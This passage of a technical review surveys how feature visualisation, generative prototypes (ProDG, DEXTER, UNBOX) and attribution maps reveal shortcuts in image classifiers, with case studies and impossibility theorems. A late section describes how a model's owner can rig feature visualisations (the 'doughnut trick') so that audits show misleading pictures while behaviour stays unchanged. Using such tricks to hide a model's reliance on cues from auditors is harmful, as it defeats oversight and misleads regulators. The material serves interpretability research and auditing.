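The class loss $L_c$ falls as the logit of class $c$ rises, and the high-frequency loss $L_{hf}$ penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels. The program also applies random affine transformations, which in the final version rescale the image by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, rotate it by up to 180 degrees and shift it by up to half its width or height. Tagade and Rumbelow adjust the pixels directly because they found that adjusting the waves that sum to the image, as standard visualisation software does, made the results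 less representative of natural images.

For 11 classes, the study compared each prototype's activations with the average activations of 100 photographs of the class. In ResNet-18, a small and widely used classifier, the mean Spearman correlation across layers was 0.54 for prototypes, 0.50 for individual photographs of the same class, and 0.41 for photographs of other classes. In InceptionV1, the figures were 0.56, 0.50 and 0.40. The study also tested visualisations from the standard software on three classes in ResNet-18. These scored 0.33 for mosquito nets, 0.22 for Alaskan malamutes and 0.31 for flutes, all below the 0.41 average for photographs of other classes. The prototypes for the same three classes scored 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54.

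Putting the ResNet-18 averages into Geirhos and colleagues' formula gives (0.54 − 0.41)/(0.50 − 0.41), or about 1.4, which makes the prototypes seem more natural than real photographs. The formula magnifies small differences, however, because it divides by the gap between photographs of the right and the wrong class. That gap is only 0.09, and each of the three averages has a spread of 0.05 or 0.06. The raw values are close together in most of the network and separate only near the end. Results also differ between layers. By rank correlation, the prototypes met Tagade and Rumbelow's own standard, which is to be closer to the class average than natural images are, in 38 of ResNet-18's 67 layers.

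A synthesised prototype can be closer to a class's average activations than a photograph, because it can leave out the particular background and camera angle that pull a photograph's activations away from that average. This makes the prototype typical of the class, but it doesn't show that the network relies on what the image contains.

Tagade and Rumbelow chose the random transformations using the same measure they later reported. They tried 125 combinations on ResNet-18 and kept the one whose goldfish prototype produced activations most similar to those of 100 goldfish photographs. This tuning probably explains only part of the result, because goldfish were not among the 11 test classes and the prototypes also did well in InceptionV1, for which the paper describes no separate tuning. The improvement over ordinary visualisation looks real, but Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that the method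 doesn't protect against the doughnut trick.

### Two predictions from two pictures

A better test of a prototype is whether someone can use it to predict the model's errors. Tagade and Rumbelow tried this with ResNet-18 and two ImageNet classes, academic gowns and mortarboards (the flat caps worn at graduations). The gown prototype prominently showed a lighter-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on lighter-skinned people. The mortarboard prototype had a much weaker trace of a face, so they predicted that the network would tend to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph contained a face.

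| Photographs | Accuracy | Probability of "academic gown" | Probability of "mortarboard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowns, lighter-skinned people | 72.5% | 0.62 | not given |
| Gowns, darker-skinned people | 60% | 0.54 | not given |
| Mortarboards without a face | 92.3% | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| Mortarboards with a face | 70.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction, but the one for gowns could easily be chance. Tagade and Rumbelow say they collected 50 photographs for each group. The usual test divides the difference between two proportions by the amount it would typically vary if the true rates were equal. With the pooled rate $\bar p=0.6625$,

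$$z=\frac{0.725-0.60}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{50}+\frac{1}{50}\right)}}\approx\frac{0.125}{0.0946}\approx 1.3.$$

Researchers normally require a $z$ of at least 1.96. If the network were equally accurate on both groups, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 19% of the time. The same 12.5-point difference would reach that threshold with about 110 photographs per group.

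The reported numbers are also inconsistent, because 72.5% of 50 photographs is 36.25. The smallest group that can give exactly 72.5% is 40, with 29 correct, and 60% of 40 is also a whole number, 24. Perhaps the researchers discarded some photographs, but the paper does not mention it. With 40 in each group, $z$ falls to about 1.2.

The evidence for the mortarboard prediction is better, although the paper does not give the group sizes. If accuracy is the share of photographs classified correctly, the smallest group that gives 92.3% is 13 and the smallest that gives 70.5% is 44. With groups of those sizes, $z$ would be only 1.6. With 39 and 44, which also fit the percentages, it would be 2.5. The average probability for "academic gown" also supports the prediction, as it rose from 0.05 to 0.25 when there was a face.

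Even so, this doesn't prove that the face causes the errors. Photographs with and without faces differ in other ways, such as how much of the picture the cap fills. Tagade and Rumbelow made sure that no gowns were visible, but they did not cover the face in a photograph and run the network again, which would have directly tested whether the network relies on it. An ordinary confusion matrix might also have shown that the network confuses gowns and mortarboards, but it would not have suggested faces as the reason, as the prototypes did.

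The original claim was that prototypes remove the need for manual inspection of training data. In this case study, real images came back in at several points, in addition to the pixel statistics and the 1,100 photographs used for the similarity test:

- To choose the transformations, the researchers used 100 goldfish photographs from the training set.
- To test the predictions, they collected photographs from the internet (about 100 for the gowns, if the stated group sizes are right) and sorted them by skin tone or by the presence of a face.
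- To confirm that the gown prototype reflected a bias in the data, they looked at ImageNet's training set. They report that lighter-skinned people are indeed over-represented, but give no count.

Only the step from the prototype to the guess was done without real images. That can still save a lot of work, because collecting 100 photographs to test a specific suspicion is much easier than searching 1.28 million images for an unknown problem. But two correct predictions about two related classes are weak evidence of how often such guesses are right, and the paper does not report how many other prototypes the researchers examined or whether any misled them. Researchers have since tried prototypes on networks with planted triggers, where they can count how many triggers the method misses.

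Carter and colleagues had already noticed that the people in their atlas of InceptionV1 had uniform skin colour, and they too suspected the training data. Finding the same pattern in two networks with two different methods makes a bias in ImageNet more plausible. It is not known whether such a bias makes ResNet-18 worse at recognising gowns on darker-skinned people.

### Letting an image generator draw the pictures

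Prototypes are easier to interpret than the earlier visualisations, but they still look synthetic. Newer methods generate images with a text-to-image model, so the results look like photographs.

ProDG, from Borycki and colleagues, also tries to separate the features that a classifier has mixed together. The classifier describes each region of an image with a list of numbers, one for each channel, and a single visual feature usually affects many channels. ProDG looks for a rotation of these lists, a matrix $U$, that gives each new channel one feature of its own. It measures success by purity. If $Z$ holds the rotated activations and channel $c$ is most active at position $(h,w)$, then

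$$\text{purity}=\frac{Z_{c,h,w}}{\lVert Z_{:,h,w}\rVert}.$$

If three channels have activations of 0, 3 and 4 at that position, the purity of the third is 4/5, or 0.8. ProDG alternates between adjusting the rotation $U$ and adjusting the text input of the image generator FLUX, so that FLUX's pictures score higher. The classifier's final layer can undo the rotation exactly, which leaves every prediction unchanged.

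That guarantee covers only the predictions, so the pictures could still be a poor guide to what a channel responds to in photographs. Borycki and colleagues asked people to choose between an explanation built from classes that strongly activated the channels and one built from random classes. On ImageNet, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 57% and 59% for two methods that take their examples from real images. But the study used only three ImageNet pictures, and it tested whether an explanation matched an image, not whether it revealed a flaw. The paper has no experiment with a known shortcut.

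Borycki and colleagues also acknowledge that specialised fields would need their own generators. A generator for chest X-rays would need chest X-rays to train on, so a hospital that cannot share its images would need another collection.

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) tested their method, DEXTER, on known shortcuts. DEXTER starts with a sentence such as "a picture of a …". The language model BERT fills in the blank, the image generator Stable Diffusion generates an image from the sentence, and the classifier scores the image. The program uses gradients to trace the score back through all three models and adjusts a list of numbers placed before BERT's input, which changes the word BERT chooses. The method needs the classifier's weights but no dataset, and takes about ten minutes per class.

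One test of DEXTER used a classifier trained on Waterbirds, a collection in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. DEXTER produced "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds. All eight words describe backgrounds, so someone who had never seen the data could have guessed that the classifier relied on the background. The result was less clear for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which few of the blond people are men. For the class "blonde", DEXTER gave "woman", "person", "head" and "girl". "Woman" and "girl" point to the correlation with gender, but "person" and "head" would fit any portrait.

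The researchers then used the words to repair the classifiers. They used CLIP to compare every training image with the words for both classes, and put images closer to the wrong class's words, such as landbirds on water, into separate groups. Retraining the classifier to do well on its worst group raised accuracy on that group from 62.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 91.3% on CelebA. Retraining with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%. The repair uses the whole labelled training set, so the "no data" label DEXTER gets in the paper's comparison of methods applies only to finding the words.

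Another of their experiments gives some evidence on ImageNet, where nobody built in the correlations. They took 15 classes for which Singla and Feizi's annotators had judged all five top features spurious, and 15 for which they had judged none spurious. When Stable Diffusion generated 100 images per class from the class name alone, the classifier recognised an average of 43 for the classes with spurious features and 86 for those without. With DEXTER's sentences as prompts, the averages were 63 and 88. Adding context therefore helped mainly where the classifier seemed to depend on it. Results varied widely between the classes with spurious features, with a standard deviation of 39 for the class name alone and 31 for DEXTER's sentences.

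DEXTER can also write a report on a classifier. The researchers trained two networks to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in the younger class and too many women in the older. DEXTER made 50 pictures for each class, and ChatGPT-4o mini captioned them and then summarised the captions. For the younger class, the report on the balanced network described no significant bias. The report on the biased network mentioned a "slight focus" on men, but only after possible biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted. These may be false alarms, perhaps reflecting Stable Diffusion's own tendencies. Human raters gave the reports an average of about 4 out of 5, but they already knew about the planted bias, so their ratings do not show that a reader would have identified it.

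### Using only the output probabilities

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses neither the classifier's training data nor its weights. A language model writes a description of at most 20 words, FLUX generates an image from it, and the classifier returns a probability for the target class. UNBOX turns the probability into a verbal hint, for example that confidence has improved but is still very low, and the language model then revises the description. UNBOX also takes individual words from successful descriptions and keeps the five that score highest.

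On Waterbirds, the search began with "a picture of a bird" and led to "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Retraining with UNBOX's words brought worst-group accuracy to 88.6%, close to DEXTER's 90.5%, though the retraining again required the training images. On ImageNet, water, waves and sea animals often triggered "snorkel" in a ResNet-50. In another network, scenes of typing triggered "space bar", whether or not the key was visible.

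These findings are not fully independent of the training data. Carnemolla and colleagues used the same 30 ImageNet classes as the DEXTER study. Annotators had already marked 15 of them, including "snorkel" and "space bar", as spurious after looking at training photographs. UNBOX also suggested shortcuts for "daisy" and "library", which are among the other 15. Those could be discoveries or mistakes, and the paper doesn't test them on real photographs. The researchers also interpreted the pictures using heat maps from Grad-CAM, an attribution method that needs the network's gradients, so an auditor with only output probabilities could not make those maps.

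It is also hard to tell when the method has failed. Carnemolla and colleagues measured how closely UNBOX's words matched the class names and captions of 100 training images per class. On captions, the ResNet-50 scored 0.63 and the other network 0.45, compared with 0.03 for random words. They add that a low score may reflect a real bias in the classifier rather than a fault in the method. That may be so, but if a close match counts as success and a poor match counts as a discovered bias, these scores cannot show that UNBOX was wrong, and only a test on real or altered images could.

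UNBOX is also slow. Each step takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, and a class can take up to 1,000 steps, or a little over four hours. Covering all of ImageNet could therefore take up to 4,200 hours, more than twice the time one person would need to look at every training photograph for five seconds. Many searches stop early, and computers can run continuously, so using UNBOX is still reasonable when the training data are unavailable.

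The more serious limitation is that the cue must be describable in words. UNBOX did poorly on "howler monkey", a class whose photographs often have dense foliage in the background. The foliage's subtle shapes and textures are difficult to describe, so changing the words barely affected the classifier's score, and the search went back and forth without settling. The traces that identified the hospital throughout Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays would probably be even harder to describe in 20 words.

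## Case studies: how shortcuts in working systems were found

Attribution maps score the parts of a real input, such as a photograph, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the image. These maps helped researchers find several well-known shortcuts that nobody had planted, although in the hospital cases the first clue did not come from the maps.

### How the scores are calculated

Suppose a classifier recognises horses from two features. Let $x_1$ be how visible a photographer's tag is and $x_2$ how visible a horse is, both from 0 to 1. The classifier's score for "horse" is $F=\min(1,\;x_1+2x_2)$. A photograph that clearly shows both has $x_1=x_2=1$ and a score of 1.

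The simplest attribution is the input gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the score rises as feature $i$ increases. In this photograph $x_1+2x_2$ is 3, well above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either feature doesn't change the score. Both gradients are therefore 0, so the map is blank even though the classifier responds to both features.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to represent the absence of all features. The method then averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

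$$IG_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad \sum_i IG_i(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

The scores therefore add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and for the baseline. In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the classifier's score reaches its cap a third of the way along. Before that, the gradients are 1 for the tag and 2 for the horse, and afterwards they are 0, so the tag gets 1/3 and the horse 2/3, which add up to 1.

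With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel a score of 0 because $x_i-x'_i=0$, so the map cannot highlight a black cue. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to meet certain requirements. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims.

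LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no gradients. It divides an image into patches, greys out random selections of them, and records the model's output $f(z)$ for each altered image $z$. It then fits a simple model $g$, usually a weighted sum, to these outputs:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $z'$ lists which patches remain, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to images closer to the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches the explanation can use. The example has four possible images, which score 1 if they contain the tag, the horse or both, and 0 if they contain neither. If all four have equal weight, the best fit is $g=0.25+0.5z'_1+0.5z'_2$, so the tag and the horse each get a coefficient of 0.5. If the empty image has almost no weight, both coefficients fall to nearly 0.

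The tag's attribution is thus 0, 1/3 or 1/2, depending on the method. Cutting the tag out of this photograph leaves the score at 1, while pasting it onto a picture of a car raises the score from 0 to 1. Finding these effects requires altering the images and running the model again, because none of the attributions measures them directly.

None of the three methods needs the training data, but they all need an input that contains the cue. If one horse photograph in five has a tag, someone would have to make maps for 14 random horse photographs to have a 95% chance of including a tagged one. The input gradient and integrated gradients also need access to the model's gradients, while LIME needs only black-box access.

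### The tag on the horse photographs

The tag in this example comes from a real case. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers that both recognised horses well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors. The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's output back through its layers. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

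For some horse photographs, the neural network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted a source tag in the lower left corner. The researchers then checked the collection and found the tag on about a fifth of the horse photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's prediction of "horse" but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

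People had found the tag by looking at individual heat maps, which is slow. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort large numbers of maps:

1. A program makes a heat map for every image of a class.
2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It groups similar maps by spectral clustering, a technique that connects each map to those most like it and looks for groups with few connections between them.
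4. It uses the eigenvalues of these connections to judge how many distinct groups there are. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated, and a person then looks at them.

For horses, SpRAy produced four groups. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two groups they highlighted the tag, in upright photographs in one and wide photographs in the other.

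SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through the neural network's heat maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so a program had padded non-square ones at the edges. In aeroplane images, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

Manual inspection could easily have revealed the horse tag. Viewing every photograph in the collection for five seconds would take about 14 hours, and a random sample of 20 horse photographs would contain about four tags. But inspection would not have shown that only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The aeroplane shortcut would have been much harder to find this way because the padding isn't in the original photographs. SpRAy still needs a collection of images that contain the cue, which in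 this case was PASCAL VOC itself.

### Wolves, huskies and newsgroup headers

Ribeiro and colleagues "intentionally" trained a bad classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow. They wanted to find out whether people would notice, so they chose 20 training photographs by hand in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier is now a popular example of a shortcut, though it is often mistakenly described as an accidental one.

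Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course looked at ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. The classifier got two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Before seeing any explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After they saw LIME's explanations for the same photographs, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted the classifier. The explanations probably helped, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without them.

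The same paper describes a shortcut that the researchers did not plant. They trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online newsgroups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

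To test the classifier outside the newsgroups, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, not much better than guessing. When they removed many of the suspicious words by hand and retrained it, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. This confirms that the removed words were a problem as a group, but it does not isolate the effect of "Posting".

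Ribeiro and colleagues say that the problem was not evident from the raw data, and that participants in an earlier study missed it even after looking at many of a classifier's mistakes. A program that counts how often each word occurs with each label would have found the word "Posting" immediately, but it would have needed the labelled messages.

### Pneumonia at other hospitals

In the pneumonia study that opened the discussion of shortcuts, the first clue was the lower AUC on X-rays from Indiana. This was weak evidence by itself because only 39 of Indiana's 3,807 X-rays showed pneumonia, so the AUC of 0.815 has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.745 to 0.885.

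Zech and colleagues also trained networks on each hospital system separately. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.802 on its own hospital's X-rays, 0.717 on those from the NIH and 0.756 on Indiana's. The NIH network scored 0.750 on its own, 0.695 on Mount Sinai's and 0.725 on Indiana's. Neither drop at Indiana was statistically significant. Differences in labelling can also cause a drop, and Mount Sinai's threshold for labelling an X-ray positive was lower than the others'. Because a drop can have causes other than a shortcut, the experiment with artificially varied pneumonia rates was necessary to confirm the shortcut.

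Testing a model at another hospital can miss shortcuts that matter within a single hospital. A separate network correctly classified all 6,254 portable X-rays in a test set as coming from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward patients who had portable X-rays and 32.8% of the emergency patients, so a pneumonia detector could use the department as a shortcut. The researchers did not test whether their detector did this.

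Zech and colleagues could not tell from the network's perfect score what it was detecting, and found out only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's X-rays were stored with black and white reversed and had distinctive text on them.

Another way to confirm that a model relies on a suspected cue is to train a second model not to use it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. This network did better than a standard one on X-rays from outside hospitals, which suggests that the standard network had relied on the beam's direction.

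### Hip fractures and scanners

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients. Before training a fracture detector, they ran the X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs and looked at how the images differed. The largest source of variation was the scanner. Networks they then trained on the X-rays identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with an AUC of 0.78.

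This shows that the information was available to the fracture detector, but not that the detector used it. To test whether it did, the researchers matched patients with and without fractures on other characteristics. For example, if 80% of X-rays with fractures come from scanner A, compared with 20% of those without, a rule based only on the scanner has an AUC of 0.80. If researchers choose the X-rays without fractures so that 80% of them also come from scanner A, the rule's AUC falls to 0.50, while a detector that recognises fractures should still work.

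| Test set | AUC of the fracture detector |
|---|---|
| Full test set (5,970 X-rays) | 0.78 |
| Half with fractures, chosen without matching | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient characteristics, including recent falls and pain | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables, including scanner and priority of the order | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58, so the detector may have been no better than chance. The study does not show how much of the drop was due to the scanner, because the final step matched all the hospital variables together. Matching may also have made the task harder by selecting patients without fractures who more closely resembled those with fractures.

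The result does not hold for every fracture detector. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on the data from another group's hip-fracture model, the model's AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match. Their method requires test images with detailed patient and hospital records, but it doesn't require the training images or X-rays from a second hospital.

### COVID-19 detectors

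Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that these groups had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources was perfectly correlated with the disease.

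DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19-positive X-rays, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The second was meant to be less biased, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. On new X-rays from the sources they were trained on, the networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995. On each other's datasets, their AUCs were 0.76 and 0.70, so they lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Using simpler models did not reduce the drop, and neither did counting X-rays as positive only when a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

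DeGrave and colleagues then used heat maps to identify possible cues. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that show the left or right side of the body, arrows from published figures, and the edges of the images. They were made with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines rather than one. The baselines were COVID-negative images from the training data, though baselines from the other dataset produced similar maps. The team also trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and the reverse. The generator changed the lungs, but often changed the markers and image borders too. This step depended heavily on data, since it used X-rays of both classes from each dataset.

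To confirm that the classifier relied on the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive X-ray and a negative one. The estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to one half for the negative image. For the positive image, it fell only from more than 99.99% to 98.7%, presumably because the image still contained other evidence, genuine or not. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always caused much smaller changes in both images. The researchers also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive X-rays. This also raised the estimated probability, but only to slightly under 1%.

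The swaps are convincing evidence that the networks relied on the markers, but they were done on selected images, so they don't measure how often a marker would change the diagnosis. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score would have measured this. DeGrave and colleagues infer that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease, based on the drop in performance between datasets and the fact that some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, are the same in both.

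Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works equally well there, as chest drains might, because the model's performance won't drop. Models are also hard to repair when the source of the data and the disease are perfectly associated in the training set. Janizek explains in a 2021 account from the Allen School, the researchers' department at the University of Washington, that the usual techniques fail in this case.

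Later work checks the data itself. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* describes networks that are each trained to detect one cue, such as image sharpness. If such a "detective" can separate positive from negative X-rays, the cue is correlated with the label. This method revealed sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It cannot detect cues that the networks weren't trained to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a program that checks large collections and suggests a subset for people to review.

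### Medical audits in 2026

The MedCLIP study started from the known problem of chest drains, but automated methods are meant to work without a suspected shortcut. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) presents one for medical classifiers that needs neither the model's weights nor its training data. It does need labelled test images, and it works best when it also has radiology reports or scanner records.

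One program for finding such shortcuts was tested on classifiers with planted flaws. One classifier detected collapsed lungs, and in its training data, tubes and other devices appeared mostly in patients without the condition. The program grouped test images that had similar content and many errors, then listed words unusually common in those patients' reports, which consistently included "tube" and "line". When the program used only the images to form groups, an average of 5.7 of the 10 images most typical of a group had the planted problem. This rose to 6.4 when it also used scanner records, compared with 4.7 for a baseline that looked at all the errors together.

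The improvement is modest, and the test favored the program. The program produced up to five groups, and the researchers reported the one that best matched the flaw they had planted. An auditor who didn't know the flaw could not choose a group that way. Interpreting the words can also take expertise. In another test, the flaw affected X-rays taken from the front, and the program's clue was the word "portable". A radiologist would know that portable scanners usually take frontal X-rays, but most people would not.

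### How the clues compare

| Case | First clue | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on horse photographs | Attribution maps of individual images | Removing the tag from horses and adding it to a car |
| Padding on aeroplane photographs | Clustered attribution maps | Changing the padding |
| Headers in newsgroup messages | Attribution by LIME | Test on web pages, before and after removing suspicious words |
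| Pneumonia | Outside test set | Training on data with different pneumonia rates |
| Hip fracture | Data review (the scanner explained most variation) | Test sets matched on patient and hospital variables |
| COVID-19 | Data review (separate sources for each label) | Outside test set, then swapping markers |

Attribution maps provided the first clue in three of the six cases, and none of those three were medical. In the hospital cases, knowing where the images came from was more useful. Even after finding the tag in the horse images, the researchers had to look at the dataset to learn how common it was.

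We can't estimate from these cases how often any of the methods succeeds. Shortcuts that nobody found are missing from the table, and researchers have little reason to publish a heat-map study that found nothing. The aeroplane padding is an example of a shortcut that researchers at first missed. Estimating how many shortcuts a method misses requires models whose flaws are known in advance.

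## Theory: what an explanation can and cannot guarantee about a model

Theory, unlike case studies, can address whether a tool's output guarantees a correct conclusion for every model. Feature visualisation and the most popular kinds of attribution mostly provide no such guarantee, although the main proofs concern the worst possible model, not a typical one.

### What the highest point of a function reveals

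Feature visualisation looks for the input that makes a unit or class logit as high as possible. Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the path-similarity test, also asked how much we would learn if this search worked perfectly. They treat the unit as a function $f$ of pixel values between 0 and 1, and suppose that the tool finds its lowest and highest points exactly, along with the values there:

$$\Phi(f)=(x_{\min},\,x_{\max},\,f_{\min},\,f_{\max})$$

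A decoder $D$ is any rule that turns these four facts into predictions of $f$ for other inputs. It could be a formula or a person's way of interpreting the pictures. One simple decoder ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$. If the values run from 0 to 1, it predicts 0.5 and is never wrong by more than 0.5.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that no decoder can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For every decoder $D$ and every function $f$, there is a function $f'$ with the same lowest and highest points and the same values there, for which

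$$\max_x \big|f'(x)-D(\Phi(f'))(x)\big|\;\ge\;\frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

This holds even if the user knows that the function is a neural network, is piecewise affine (made of flat or straight-line pieces), or is monotonic (as its inputs rise, it either never falls or never rises).

The proof needs only two functions of one input. One stays at 0 until $x=0.5$ and then rises steadily to 1 at $x=1$. The other rises steadily from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=0.5$ and stays there. Both have a minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so the decoder receives the same four facts and must make the same predictions for both. At $x=0.5$, one function is 0 and the other is 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

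The same ambiguity affects the academic gown prototype, in which Tagade and Rumbelow noticed a face. Let $a$ be how clearly a gown is present and $b$ how clearly a face is present, each from 0 to 1, and compare two possible models:

$$f=0.9\max(a,b)+0.1\min(a,b),\qquad g=0.1\max(a,b)+0.9\min(a,b)$$

Models $f$ and $g$ both score 0 when an image contains neither a gown nor a face and 1 when it contains both, so a perfect visualisation of either model shows a gown and a face. But a face alone scores 0.9 in $f$ and only 0.1 in $g$, so $f$ would label ordinary portraits as gowns, while $g$ rarely would. However, $g$ would miss a gown on a hanger, which also scores 0.1 in that model. To repair the models, developers would need to train $f$ on faces without gowns and $g$ on gowns without faces, but the visualisation does not show which repair is needed.

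Even a plain weighted sum is ambiguous. The models $0.9a+0.1b$ and $0.1a+0.9b$ have the same lowest and highest points, though the first relies mostly on the gown and the second mostly on the face.

Geirhos and colleagues considered three questions about a new input, the last of which is the easiest. The table shows what a decoder can guarantee for each kind of function.

| What the user knows about the function | Exact value? | Value within a small margin? | Closer to the highest or the lowest value? |
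|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or not | No | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is piecewise affine | No | No | No |
| It is monotonic | No | No | No |
| It is convex (never above the straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No | No |
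| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two exceptions at the bottom hold because two points determine a straight line and one point determines a constant. If a function of one input must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1, limiting its slope to 1 also forces it to be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, both functions from the proof are possible and the guarantee disappears. Image classifiers are often much steeper than this, since tiny changes to the pixels can change their answers. For convex functions, Geirhos and colleagues prove an unavoidable error of a quarter of the range instead of half.

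Replacing the synthesised image with the photographs that most activate a unit does not avoid the problem. Two simple functions can have the same top five or ten inputs and still behave differently on inputs close to them. The theorem therefore also applies to projects in which people judged a feature from its five most activating training images. Singla and Feizi sensibly checked images further down the ranking as well, which gave them information about the feature away from its peak.

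### When the model's owner wants to mislead

An outside auditor also has to consider that the owner may have tampered with the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues' doughnut trick, which barely lowered the network's accuracy, needs only simple arithmetic. Let $x$ be the activation of the doughnut unit and $y$ that of the feather unit, and let $z$ be 1 if an added classifier recognises the input as a photograph and 0 if not. For any $k$ at least as large as both activations, the new unit computes

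$$N=\max(0,\,x-kz)+\max(0,\,y+kz-k).$$

With $x=3$, $y=7$ and $k=10$, a photograph produces $0+7=7$, which is the feather unit's activation, and a synthesised image produces $3+0=3$, which is the doughnut unit's activation.

Another of their methods needs no added classifier. Visualisations usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added computations that switch on only above the normal range. The visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then looked nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

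A company might do this to hide from a regulator that its model relies on gender, if it found that removing this reliance lowered accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation is not a reliable audit tool for anyone who did not train the model. They assume that the auditor uses a fixed method, so an auditor who varied the method might catch some tricks. But looking for suspicious extra units would not be enough, because other researchers have manipulated visualisations just by training a network further.

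An important weakness of these tricks is that they are designed to leave the model's behaviour on real inputs almost unchanged. A model that relies on a hospital's tag still does so after its owner has altered its visualisations, so an auditor who pastes the tag onto real X-rays and compares the outputs would still find the problem.

### Attribution scores and guessing

Attribution starts from a real input, but this does not solve the problem. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit for every attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores $\phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the input $x$ and its average output over some comparison inputs $X'$:

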